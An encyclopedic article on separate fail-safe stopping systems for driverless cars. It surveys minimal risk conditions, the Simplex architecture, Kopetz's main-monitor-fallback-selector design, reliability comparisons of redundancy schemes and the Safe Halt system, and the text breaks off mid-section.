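# Separate fail-safe controllers for autonomous vehicles

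## What a separate stopping system does and the terms used for it

A separate fail-safe controller is a second, usually simpler, control system in an autonomous vehicle whose only task is to stop the vehicle when the normal driving system fails. Engineers often call this controller the fallback and the normal driving system the main system. The main system commonly relies on learned models, which are neural networks trained on driving data whose behavior developers cannot fully verify in advance. Fallback designs vary widely, mainly in how much they share with the main system.

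A driverless car traveling on a highway at 108 kilometers per hour covers 30 meters every second. If its main computer freezes at that speed, the car needs ten seconds and 150 meters to stop with moderate braking, at 3 meters per second squared. During those ten seconds, something other than the frozen computer has to steer along the lane, watch for traffic ahead and work the brakes.

Switching off is an acceptable response to a fault in a driver-assistance system. The lane-keeping function stops, a warning sounds, and the driver, who should already be watching the road, continues driving. Ackermann (2023), a dissertation on an emergency-stop system named Safe Halt, notes that a driverless car cannot hand control back to a human, so an automated fallback has to take over. The fallback must keep driving the car for a short time to bring it to a stop.

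### Levels of automation and the minimal risk condition

How much of this the machine must do depends on the level of automation. The usual scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and comes from J3016, published by the engineering association SAE International and titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (current edition 2026). At Level 2, the car supports the driver with both steering and speed, and the driver supervises continually. At Level 3, the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a human has to take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4, it also drives itself under defined conditions, and nobody has to step in to keep the risk down. From Level 3 upward, the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task are called an automated driving system (ADS).

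When a trip cannot safely continue, the car performs a minimal risk maneuver (MRM), such as braking in its lane or pulling over. The maneuver is meant to end in a minimal risk condition (MRC), which the 2021 edition of J3016 describes as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Level 4 differs from Level 3 largely because a Level 4 car must be able to reach an MRC without the human. According to the 2021 wording, reproduced in Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *dynamic driving task fallback*, a Level 3 car may reach an MRC by itself in some cases, such as when there is a clear shoulder beside it, but is not guaranteed to do so in all cases.

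What counts as an MRC is less settled than the definition suggests. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) bases the appropriate behavior on the vehicle's surroundings and condition. This is sensible but leaves a loophole, described in a commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. If the MRC is the best stop that a given ADS can still achieve, a car that can only ever stop in its own lane always achieves it and therefore qualifies as Level 4.

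The commentary proposes distinguishing an attainable MRC from an expected one. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no system could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both the attainable and the expected MRC. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the ADS can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. A stop in the lane may be all it can attain, but the expected MRC is still a stop on the shoulder, because the road and the rest of the vehicle would have allowed it. By this standard, a fallback that can only brake in its lane falls short whenever a shoulder is within reach, even if it lacks the equipment to get there.

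### Who performs the maneuver

The sources also disagree about who performs the maneuver. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, compared four of them:

- J3016 names the user or the ADS.
- ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, names no actor.
- ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on the safety of automated driving, assigns the maneuver to the ADS.
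- Ackermann uses a system separate from the ADS.

Part of the disagreement is about what "ADS" means. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) shows Safe Halt as one of four subsystems inside the ADS, next to the normal driving function. In both accounts the stopping system is separate from the main system. It is also separate from the ADS if "ADS" means only the part that usually drives, but not if it means everything that automates the driving.

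J3016 uses the term "failure mitigation strategy" for a stop that the vehicle performs after the ADS has failed completely. It distinguishes this from reaching an MRC and treats it as out of scope. A fallback built for this case can therefore fall outside the standard vocabulary, although the Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that it is still a matter for designers and regulators. Some approval rules make the maneuver a legal duty.

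### Why a stopped car may not be in a safe state

Stolte and colleagues argue that a stopped car is not necessarily safe. They define a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", which presupposes a threshold of risk that society accepts. An MRC is the condition that the car's safety mechanisms bring about after certain events. A car stopped in the fast lane of an unlit highway may still be above the threshold, even if no safer stop was possible. The draft of ISO 21448 equated the MRC with a safe state, while ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes the two.

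Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. In earlier work, several of the researchers behind the Brettin paper simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that, on their assumptions, braking this way can be unsafe. A fallback with no view of the road would brake in much the same way. Brettin and colleagues reject the term "minimal risk maneuver" for any stop that takes no account of the surroundings.

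The drawback of looking for a better place to stop is that a damaged car has to drive for longer. Ackermann therefore selects the MRC to suit the situation and describes it by two quantities, the length of the maneuver and the risk that remains once the car has stopped.

Two further terms describe what a system does after a fault. A *fail-safe* system gives up its normal function and moves to a well-defined condition in which it stays safe. A *fail-operational* system keeps performing a needed function, perhaps in reduced form. Stolte and colleagues found that many authors blur the two, and proposed a stricter scheme. For any combination of faults *f*, they give the system a value *o(f)*:

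- *o(f)* = 1 if it is in a safe state and still performs its function.
- *o(f)* = 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer performs its function. This is fail-safe.
- *o(f)* = −1 otherwise. This is fail-unsafe.

Within the first group they reserve "fail-operational" for systems that lose no required performance, and call the others "fail-degraded".

Their example is a steering system with two electric motors on one steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism sets its torque to zero. Motor A is fail-safe because it has stopped working in a harmless way. If motor B alone can supply all the torque the car requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B can supply less, but enough to steer safely, the steering is fail-degraded. The same reasoning applies to the whole car. A car that fails safely by pulling over needs brakes and steering that keep working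 after a fault, so those systems cannot simply shut off as motor A does.

The scheme also shows what a fallback should achieve. A fault may leave the main system at −1, unable to keep the car safe. If Safe Halt then takes over and brings the car to its MRC, the ADS as a whole scores 0. But this holds only if the MRC is a safe state. Stolte and colleagues concede in a footnote that they presume a proof of this and leave it to further research.

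### The Simplex architecture

A second system can be more trustworthy than the one that has just failed if it is simple enough to verify. Sha (2001) proposed relying on simplicity in this way in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and questioned the common belief that software becomes robust when engineers build several different versions of it in the hope that they will not all fail together. The resulting design, known as the Simplex architecture, pairs a simple, verifiable controller with a complex one that nobody can fully verify. A run-time check selects which of the two is in control.

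Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the principle with a sorting program. Suppose there are two programs for putting a list in order. Bubble sort is slow, but its correctness is provable. The other program is fast and too complicated to verify. The safe way to use the fast one goes as follows:

1. Run the two programs in separate virtual machines, so that the fast one cannot corrupt the slow one.
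2. Let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or alter any.
3. Set a timer, and when the fast program finishes, check that its output really is in order. Checking takes far less work than sorting.
4. If the answer is late or wrong, let bubble sort do the job.

The combination always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program does. It is also never much worse than bubble sort, and usually a lot better.

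Nobody can check that a single steering command for a physical machine is correct in the way they can check that a list is in order. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still recover the machine after it carried out the command. If it might not be able to, the system rejects the command. Otherwise, the system accepts the complex controller's command without proof that it is correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

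A car must switch to its fallback system early enough to avoid a collision. If the main system has already brought the car within ten meters of a stationary truck at highway speed, even a simple, well-verified fallback will not help. A car therefore needs a monitor, which checks whether the main system's output is safe, and a selector, which controls which system's commands reach the brakes and steering.

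Simplex is still widely used as a starting point. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as the basis for supervising learned controllers in operation. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that designers mostly handle faults inside the vehicle by detecting them and then switching to a fail-safe response.

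A car in traffic fits the pattern less neatly than a sorting program, though. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tried the design on two machines with neural-network controllers. One was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm keeps upright. Its physics is simple enough that the team could calculate the region from which the safe controller can recover. The other was a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. It is hard to write equations that cover every unsafe situation for such a vehicle, so the team set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. The fallback prevented faults from the learned component in both cases. But the rover's limits depend on knowing where the obstacles are, and on a public road the failure may be in detecting them.

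### What designers can separate

A fallback may be "separate" in one sense of the word but not in another. The table lists the main senses. A shared part can lead to a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components together.

| Part | What separation looks like | What can go wrong if both systems share it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | The fallback runs on its own processor or circuit board | One hardware defect stops both |
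| Power | The fallback has its own battery or supply circuit | One short circuit cuts off both |
| Sensors | The fallback has its own cameras, radar or laser scanners | Dirt or glare blinds both |
| Software | Different code, operating system and, ideally, method | Both contain the same error |
| Network | The fallback has its own wiring to the brakes and steering | A broken or overloaded line blocks both sets of commands |
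| Actuators | A second brake circuit or steering motor | The fallback sends correct commands to a dead brake |
| Supplier | A different company or team builds the fallback | Both inherit one misunderstanding or one bad batch of parts |
| Update path | Separate servers, signing keys and release dates | One faulty or malicious update reaches both |

Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* describes how aircraft once had separate fault-tolerant computer systems for the autopilot, the autothrottle and flight management, so that a fault in one could not readily spread to another. Cars have less room for separate computers. Nesti and colleagues point out that separate platforms duplicate hardware, which is a problem in vehicles with tight limits on size, weight and power. They put both controllers on a single chip and kept them apart with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides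 one computer into isolated virtual ones. This separates the software and the operating systems and protects the safe controller from an attack on the other virtual computer, but it does not protect against a failure of the chip.

Duplicate hardware is also not enough on its own, because two computers that run the same neural network will tend to make the same mistake when they encounter the same unfamiliar object. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues for functional redundancy for this reason, meaning different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A stopping system can also depend on the main system for information. Safe Halt, for example, has its own obstacle detection but follows a path to the stopping place supplied by the main system.

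### Integrity levels and freedom from interference

Carmakers usually decide how much rigor each of these parts needs by using ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. For each way a function could fail, engineers assess how badly people could get hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how well the people involved could still avert the harm. They then set a safety goal with an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. Higher levels have stricter requirements for design, testing and hardware reliability.

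An ASIL is assigned to a safety goal, and the parts that serve that goal inherit it. Schrade, for example, analyzed purely electromechanical brakes and concluded that the ability to brake at least gently must meet ASIL D. Removing the driver tends to raise the ASIL, since nobody on board can correct a failure.

Parts with different levels often have to work together. In Sha's aviation example, an autopilot with the highest certification takes commands from a guidance system that is too complex to be certified above a middling level. ISO 26262 allows such mixtures in cars if they have *freedom from interference*, meaning that a fault in one part must not spread to another and cause it to violate a safety requirement. A runaway program in the main system might overwrite the fallback's memory, occupy the processor so that the fallback reacts too late, or flood the network with meaningless messages.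 Nesti and colleagues guard against some of these problems by reserving memory bandwidth and dividing the processor's cache.

Freedom from interference covers only faults that spread from one part to another. If a shared power supply fails, the main system and the fallback both fail, although neither has interfered with the other. ISO 26262 has a stronger requirement, *independence*, which also rules out failures with a common cause. Engineers may divide an ASIL D requirement between two parts and develop each to a lower integrity level only if they can show that the parts are sufficiently independent.

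## The four-part design of main system, monitor, fallback and selector

In 2020 the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed an architecture for driverless cars with four parts: a main system, a monitor, a fallback and a selector. If any one part fails, the others should still be able to stop the car. The Autonomous, an industry community that the supplier TTTech Auto started in 2019, later compared the available architectures. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), its working group found that the most suitable ones for its reference case combined a driving unit, a checker and a fallback, as Kopetz's design does.

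The design is meant to meet a demanding reliability target. In TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, Wilfried Steiner of TTTech Labs suggests that a Level 4 system should fail no more than about 10⁻⁸ times per hour, or once in ten thousand years. Chips and software fail much more often than that, so the system has to keep working when one fails. Steiner treats the main system, the monitor and the fallback as *fault-containment units*, each of which is assumed to fail as a whole. If one chip in the main computer breaks, engineers treat the entire computer as faulty and assume that it may then send any sequence of messages.

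In the Simplex architecture, a run-time check decides both whether a command is acceptable and which controller is in charge. Checking a car's trajectory requires a model of the surrounding traffic, which makes the check hard to verify. Kopetz's design splits the two jobs between a monitor, which does the complicated checking, and a selector, which only acts on the result and so can remain simple enough to verify.

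### One control cycle

Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, describe which part sends what to which. In their version the main system is a Level 2 system, the kind that a driver would otherwise supervise. There are two identical selectors, so that one can fail without consequences. Each control cycle goes as follows:

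1. The main system plans a trajectory, a series of timed waypoints, and calculates the matching commands for steering, powertrain and brakes. It sends these to the monitor and to both selectors.
2. The fallback does the same with a trajectory for a minimal risk maneuver. It runs all the time, so a stop is ready whenever the car needs one.
3. Each selector sends a copy of what it has received back to the monitor.
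4. The monitor checks both trajectories against its own model of the surroundings. It rejects a trajectory that passes through a spot where it has detected a pedestrian, for example. It also checks that the selectors' copies match what it received itself.
5. The monitor sends its verdicts on both trajectories to the selectors.
6. The selectors forward the main system's commands if the monitor has approved them. Otherwise they forward the fallback's commands.
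7. The brakes and steering use a simple protocol to pick one set of commands per cycle.

The copies in step 3 guard against Byzantine faults, in which a broken component sends different messages to different recipients. A faulty main system might send the monitor a plan for gentle braking but send the selectors a command to swerve left. Without the copies, the monitor would approve the braking and the selectors would carry out the swerve.

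### What happens when a part fails

A main system, monitor or fallback can fail silently, by producing no output, or erratically, by producing wrong output that may look valid. Drago and colleagues assume the selectors can only fail silently. Steiner suggests achieving this with established techniques such as lock-step, in which two processors run the same program and the unit shuts down if their results differ.

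| Failure | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Main system is silent, or erratic and the monitor rejects its output | Selectors switch to the fallback | Controlled stop |
| Fallback is silent, or erratic and the monitor rejects its output | Main system switches to planning only a stop | Controlled stop |
| Monitor is silent | Neither trajectory has approval | Pre-buffered stop, which may fail |
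| Monitor wrongly rejects a sound trajectory from the main system | Selectors switch to the fallback | Unnecessary stop |
| Monitor wrongly approves an unsafe trajectory from the unit in control | Selectors forward it | Unsafe |
| Main system and fallback are both silent or rejected | Selectors have nothing to forward | Pre-buffered stop, which may fail |
| One selector is silent | The other carries on | Car keeps driving |
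| Both selectors are silent | No commands arrive | Pre-buffered stop, which may fail |

The pre-buffered stop is the last resort. The car can carry out this stored maneuver without new planning, but traffic may have changed since the car stored it.

Losing the fallback ends the trip even though the main system still works, because a car that continued would have no backup for the next fault. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adopts the same rule as a design principle, under which the car should go to a minimal risk condition if the supervising channel fails.

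Checking all the combinations by hand is error-prone, so Steiner's team used model checking, in which a program works through every possible failure scenario. They report that the architecture is safe. This result depends on the parts failing in the ways the team assumed. It covers how the parts are connected, so it cannot show that the monitor represents the road accurately.

### False alarms and missed hazards

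The monitor can err by rejecting a safe trajectory (a false alarm) or accepting a dangerous one (a missed hazard). False alarms cause needless stops, which carry risks in traffic.

One way to estimate the safety of the whole car is to multiply the rate at which the main system creates hazards by the fraction of those hazards that the monitor fails to avert. If the main system creates one hazard every 1,000 hours and the monitor averts 99% of them, the car crashes about once every 100,000 hours. This method is attractive because developers could measure the monitor once and then keep improving the main system.

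Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory", because the monitor's success rate depends on which hazards the main system creates. Suppose that further training halves the rate of hazards in the example, to one every 2,000 hours. If the remaining hazards are harder to handle, the monitor may avert only 97% of them. The car would then crash about once in 67,000 hours, which is more often than before the training, even though the main system creates fewer hazards.

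To see whether this could happen in practice, they trained a neural network to drive a simulated car at up to 50 kilometers per hour. A separate monitor with a laser scanner triggered emergency braking when it detected a hazard. They saved the network at successive stages of training and tested each version on the same routes, first without the monitor. They then replayed each run with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. They counted any earlier alarm as false.

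Further training sometimes made the monitor less effective, and the researchers concluded that it could even make the network safer but the car less safe. The network was at an early stage of training, so the effect may be a different size in a commercial system. However, the experiment left out crashes caused by false alarms, which are another way an improved main system could make the car less safe. For example, the main system might learn bold maneuvers that it can complete safely but that prompt the monitor to brake hard. Developers therefore need to test the main system and monitor together after every significant update.

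### How the monitor sees the road

A monitor that uses the main system's own model of the surroundings can catch bad planning, but it will miss any pedestrian the main system has missed. This matters because many problems in automated driving occur without a breakdown. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of cases in which test drivers or systems ended automated driving. The analysis attributed 14% of them to faults and 69% to *functional insufficiencies*, which are limitations of a function that become dangerous in particular circumstances.

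Giving the monitor its own model of the surroundings addresses this, but creates a new source of false alarms. The monitor's model is often simpler and may contain an object that does not exist. The car then switches to a fallback that brakes harshly and unnecessarily. Some designs also compare the monitor's model directly with the main system's, which can reveal a perception error before it becomes dangerous. But the outputs of two different perception systems constantly differ in ways that do not matter, and each difference can stop the car.

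Another option is to let the main system drive only through space that both models show as free. A ghost object then makes the car steer around an empty patch of road, which is much better than an emergency stop, but this restriction also makes normal driving more cautious.

Hanselaar and colleagues designed the Safety Shell to reduce unnecessary stops. It cross-checks several different driving channels and arbitrates between them, aiming to continue the journey where possible. In the team's own simulations, it was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available more of the time. However, each additional channel adds hardware and software to the car.

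### Voting, layers and AD-EYE

Drago and colleagues compared Kopetz's architecture with three others. All four use simple, duplicated selectors or voters and a pre-buffered stop as the last resort.

The first alternative is *triple modular redundancy*, in which three equal channels each perform the whole driving task and two voters compare the results. The channels run different software to make shared errors less likely, so they may produce different trajectories even when all three are working. For example, one channel might pass a cyclist while another waits behind, and both choices could be safe. The voters therefore check for outputs that are similar enough rather than identical. The car follows two channels if they agree and performs its pre-buffered stop if all three disagree. Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology, has its own decision rule for combining channels that may disagree.

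Voting can go wrong if two faulty channels produce the same wrong output and outvote the sound one. It can also go wrong, less obviously, if two channels go silent, because the voters then accept whatever the third one sends and nothing checks whether it is safe.

Wagner and colleagues described a layered design in a European patent. The upper layer has a main system and a monitor called a safety gate, and the lower layer has a fallback and its own safety gate. If the main system or its gate fails, the lower layer stops the car. If the lower layer fails, the upper layer can continue the journey. This is the main difference from Kopetz's architecture, in which one monitor checks both driving units and the loss of any complex part ends the trip.

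AD-EYE was developed by Mohan and Törngren at KTH in Stockholm. Its first channel is the main system, which drives the car, and its second contains a monitor and a fallback as separate components. The monitor uses simplified perception to maintain a "permissive envelope", a changing set of limits within which the main system may operate. If the main system leaves the envelope, the selectors switch to the fallback, which stops the car using prevalidated paths and its own simplified perception. AD-EYE does not check the logical correctness of the fallback's output.

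### Comparing the four designs

To compare the designs, Drago and colleagues modeled a Level 4 car on a highway. Their models are stochastic activity networks, in which components fail at random at rates that the modeler chooses. At any time the car is either working, safe (it has made a controlled stop) or unsafe (it has lost control or done something hazardous). The baseline assumptions were:

- **Complex parts:** main systems, monitors and fallbacks each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years of continuous operation.
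- **Simple parts:** selectors and voters fail at 10⁻⁶ per hour.
- **Shared causes:** 87.5% of failures in complex parts are independent. The other 12.5% are common-cause failures.
- **Type of failure:** 30% of failures in complex parts are erratic and 70% are silent.
- **Last resort:** the pre-buffered stop succeeds 85% of the time.
- **Voting:** sound channels disagree at a high, medium or low rate, set at 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per hour.

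They calculated results at 5,000, 15,000, 25,000 and 35,000 operating hours, and also for the very long run. The two main measures are:

- *Safety* = 1 − P(unsafe)
- *Reliability* = 1 − P(unsafe) − P(safe stop)

A car that has stopped safely therefore counts as a success for safety but a failure for reliability. The analysis also includes the average time until a car stops working, whether it ends up safe or unsafe.

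| Measure | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Safety up to 35,000 hours | Layered; Kopetz; voting with low disagreement; AD-EYE; voting with medium disagreement; voting with high disagreement |
| Reliability | Voting with low or medium disagreement; layered; AD-EYE; Kopetz; voting with high disagreement |
| Final outcome (chance that the trip eventually ends in a safe stop) | AD-EYE; Kopetz; voting with high disagreement; then voting with medium or low disagreement and the layered design |

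Kopetz's architecture becomes safer than low-disagreement voting only over longer operating times. The average time to failure follows much the same pattern as reliability.

### Why the rankings differ

The layered design ranks first for safety and near the bottom for final outcome. The rankings can differ because the two measures cover different periods. Safety at 35,000 hours is the chance that a car has not crashed by then, so a car that is still driving counts as safe. The final outcome is how the car's working life ends. The model includes no repairs, so every car eventually stops or crashes.

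The layered design does well at first because it handles a silent monitor better than Kopetz's architecture does. In Kopetz's architecture, a silent monitor triggers the pre-buffered stop, which fails 15% of the time. Since 70% of monitor failures are silent, about one monitor failure in ten (0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105) leads straight to an unsafe state. In the layered design, if the main system's safety gate goes silent, the lower layer can still make a controlled stop.

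The layered design loses this advantage over time because it keeps driving after its lower layer has failed. The next failure in the upper layer then leaves the car with only the pre-buffered stop, or with a dangerous trajectory that a faulty gate has approved. Voting with little disagreement has the same problem because it keeps the car driving with fewer and fewer working channels. Kopetz's architecture avoids this by ending the trip at the first failure of a complex part, which makes it less reliable.

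High-disagreement voting performs badly for another reason. Working channels disagree at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the rate at which any one of them fails. If each disagreement triggers a pre-buffered stop and 15% of those stops fail, the result is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ unsafe outcomes per hour even when no component has failed, which is higher than the assumed failure rate of a whole driving channel.

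AD-EYE's results need more careful reading because its model counts a car with a latent fault as working. If the fallback stops producing output, the system detects this and the main system stops the car. If the fallback's output becomes erratic, AD-EYE has no check to detect the error, so the car drives on. When the main system later fails, the selectors hand control to the faulty fallback and the car becomes unsafe.

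When Drago and colleagues raised the share of erratic failures from 10% to 50%, AD-EYE's average time to failure rose rather than fell, partly because more cars were driving with a broken fallback that nobody had noticed. Kopetz's architecture also lasted longer, but for a less worrying reason. Silent failures often trigger its pre-buffered stop at once, while erratic ones may lead to a controlled stop that takes slightly longer.

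AD-EYE still comes out slightly ahead of Kopetz's architecture on final outcome. Drago and colleagues attribute this to the number of emergency maneuvers in Kopetz's design, each of which carries some risk. Varying the success rate of the pre-buffered stop between 75% and 95% shifted the final outcome most for AD-EYE and Kopetz's architecture, which rely on it most heavily. The layered and voting designs were more sensitive to the share of erratic failures, because they let failures accumulate.

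### What the comparison leaves out

Drago and colleagues assumed the failure rates rather than measuring them, and say that no established reference data exist. They based the other values on preliminary estimates and on guidelines agreed with the working group of The Autonomous. When they changed the failure rates uniformly, the rankings stayed stable, but this does not test what would happen if one design had better components than another.

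The model also uses the same failure rate for the fallback as for the main system. Engineers build a simple fallback largely because they expect it to fail less often than a complicated main system, but the comparison leaves out this expected benefit. It also doesn't assign a lower share of common-cause failures to designs with more varied components. The rankings therefore compare how the parts are arranged, and are of little use for judging the value of simplicity or diversity.

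The model makes other important simplifications. It assumes that components never age, that nobody repairs them, and that faults are detected immediately. A real car at highway speed may travel a long way before its monitor detects a fault. The study covers only highway driving, and the researchers had no data from real vehicles to test the model against.

Two of the five authors, Antlanger and Drenkelforth, work for TTTech Auto, and the paper credits them with conceptualization. The company has an interest in the subject, since Steiner's article promotes Kopetz's architecture and TTTech Auto's tools for analyzing such designs. However, the results do not obviously favor that architecture, which ranks second for safety and close to last for reliability.

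### How much a shared cause matters

A calculation shows why engineers worry so much about common causes. It assumes that a main system and a fallback each fail 10⁻⁵ times per hour and that, as in the baseline above, 12.5% of those failures come from causes that affect both.

The rate at which a shared cause disables both is

0.125 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The independent failure rate of each channel is 0.875 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The chance that both fail independently within the same hour is

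(0.875 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹¹.

Shared causes are about 16,000 times more likely to disable both channels than independent failures are. They raise the pair's failure rate to 125 times Steiner's target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. To meet the target, engineers would have to cut shared causes from 12.5% of failures to 0.1%. Reducing each channel's other failures would hardly help.

The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that every shared cause disables both channels completely. Its figure for independent failures is optimistic because it only includes cases where both channels fail within the same hour. Unless the car tests the fallback regularly, a fault there may go unnoticed for much longer, which gives the main system far more time to fail as well.

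Fraunhofer's article names sufficient independence between subsystems as a key challenge in turning these designs into real hardware and software.

### The case for a simple, isolated fallback

The main argument for simplicity, made by Sha, is that engineers can verify a simple system. Törngren and colleagues point out that a second copy of the main system may keep the car running after a breakdown, but it runs the same software that engineers could not verify. They recommend a deterministic supervising channel that uses transparent, model-based algorithms. The main system can then have a lower integrity level, since the supervisor is responsible for detecting when the main system exceeds its limits.

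*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) applies formal proof to the Simplex architecture. A proof of safety normally requires a model of the system, and nobody has a usable model of a large learned controller. With Simplex, engineers can treat the main controller as a black box and prove properties of the simple controller and the switching logic. They can also add another simple controller underneath the first that guarantees a weaker form of safety in especially hostile conditions.

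Perception Simplex, the predecessor of *Synergistic Simplex*, gives an idea of what such a guarantee looks like. Its safety layer detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm. An obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* is certain to register if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* were 0.2 meters, for example, the guarantee would cover an obstacle 60 meters away only if it were at least 0.8 meters tall. From this limit, engineers can calculate a maximum speed at which the car will be able to stop in time. Nobody can currently derive a comparable guarantee for a large neural network.

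A second argument is that a separate fallback can have a different design, which reduces common-cause failures. Törngren and colleagues support this but share Sha's doubts about writing several versions of a program. The aviation software guideline DO-178B discourages relying mainly on multiple versions because their benefit is very hard to quantify. Törngren and colleagues prefer what they call structured diversity, in which the second channel is deliberately simpler and has a specific role in recovery.

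Steiner also favors architectures with a monitor, but in TTTech Auto's *Enabling safe self-driving cars by using monitors*, he says the open research questions include how to build the monitor and which connections it may have to other parts.

### The case against

The most common objection is that a simple system has a poorer view of the road. Hanselaar and colleagues argue that simple fallbacks make highway driving difficult because they may leave the car in the fast lane. Törngren and colleagues favor a simpler supervisor but raise the same problem with tunnels, and they conclude that the supervisor must be able to drive to the side of the road. However, each ability that engineers add makes the fallback harder to verify.

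*Synergistic Simplex* criticizes strict isolation more directly. The safety layer in Perception Simplex can detect an obstacle but not identify it, and its only response is a full stop. This makes the car overcautious even when the learned system is working properly. The safety layer could do better with lane positions, but these come from the learned system, and safety standards do not allow a safety layer to use such unverifiable information.

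The proposed solution lets information flow both ways under strict conditions. When a planned action fails the safety layer's check, the safety layer first sends the main system the violated limits and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. If not, the safety layer takes over. The proof shows that the chosen action is always safe, provided that the check never approves an unsafe action, a safe action is always available, and the safety layer is operating within its stated limits.

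Information passed from the learned system to the safety layer needs more care because it could carry errors. The paper classifies each learned function by its relationship to obstacle detection, the function that the safety layer protects. Lane detection is the favorable case because neither function depends on the other's output. The safety layer can therefore use the learned system's lane information in normal driving, which reduces the drawbacks of isolating the two systems. But if the main computer fails, the safety layer receives no lane information.

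The extra parts also add cost. In *Fail operational strategies*, Schorn (2021) describes the choice of architecture as a constant trade-off of redundancy and diversity against economic requirements. *A Fail-safe Architecture for Automated Driving* therefore proposes a lightweight design that avoids "an overly redundant setup".

Adding parts also increases the number of possible failure combinations. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) examines a vehicle control system with a normal mode and three fallback channels. Its arbitration logic has to choose the correct fallback for every combination of failed control units, communication lines and power supplies.

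The last objection concerns the decision to switch. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a Simplex system to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and describes the switching logic as the key challenge. The instructor has to intervene early enough to prevent a crash, but not so early that the lesson becomes pointless. The paper's method calculates, while the car is moving, every position the car could reach in the near future. If that region overlaps with an obstacle, or with the region another vehicle could reach, the safety controller takes over.

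Törngren and colleagues add that the interaction between two channels can create failures that neither would have alone. Kopetz addresses this by keeping the selector very small, but carmakers do not always do so. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) studies a BMW design with a normal channel and a fallback channel. The design spreads its switching logic across several control units, so engineers have no single small selector to verify on its own.

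## Dedicated stopping computers in research and commercial vehicles

German researchers built a separate stopping system, Safe Halt, into the four driverless prototypes of UNICARagil, a project funded by the federal research ministry. The prototypes are a private car, a taxi, a delivery van and a shuttle bus, intended mainly for city streets. They are designed without a steering wheel or pedals for passengers, so nobody on board can take over. Ackermann documents Safe Halt down to individual equations, while companies developing commercial systems disclose much less.

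Ackermann considered two simpler alternatives. The first is a second complete driving system. This would cover hardware failures, but it would probably not cope with a situation that defeats the first system, because developers who knew how to handle that situation would have designed the first system to do so. The vehicle would still have to end its trip after switching to the second system, since it would have no further backup. The second alternative is to brake on the spot. This needs little equipment, but the vehicle stops wherever it happens to be, and sudden braking endangers the traffic behind.

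Safe Halt is a compromise between the two. It follows a path the main system has already planned and uses its own sensors to avoid collisions.

### The emergency path

During normal driving, the main system's planner calculates both the trajectory for the trip and an emergency path from the vehicle's current position to a suitable stopping place. It updates the emergency path at least ten times per second and sends it to Safe Halt, which stores the latest version. If the planner stops working, Safe Halt has a path that is about a tenth of a second old.

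The path lists positions, headings and maximum speeds, but no times. Suppose the vehicle must cross a curb 40 meters ahead at walking pace. If a timed plan scheduled the slowdown after eight seconds, and a pedestrian delayed the vehicle for five, the vehicle would slow down in the wrong place. A speed limit attached to the curb's position stays correct however long the vehicle takes to get there.

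The maximum speeds along the path produce a maneuver with three stages:

1. The vehicle brakes firmly in its own lane, at no more than 4 meters per second squared, so that other drivers have time to react.
2. It continues to the stopping place at a low "creep speed".
3. It comes to a gentle stop.

Ackermann leaves the creep speed open because it involves a trade-off. A fast vehicle may be unable to stop within the range of its sensors, while a slow one is an unexpected obstacle for other drivers. At 2 meters per second, for example, a vehicle with 100 meters to go would be an obstacle for 50 seconds.

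### How Safe Halt takes over

The vehicle has a self-perception function, which collects status reports from all the other components. Control passes to Safe Halt as follows:

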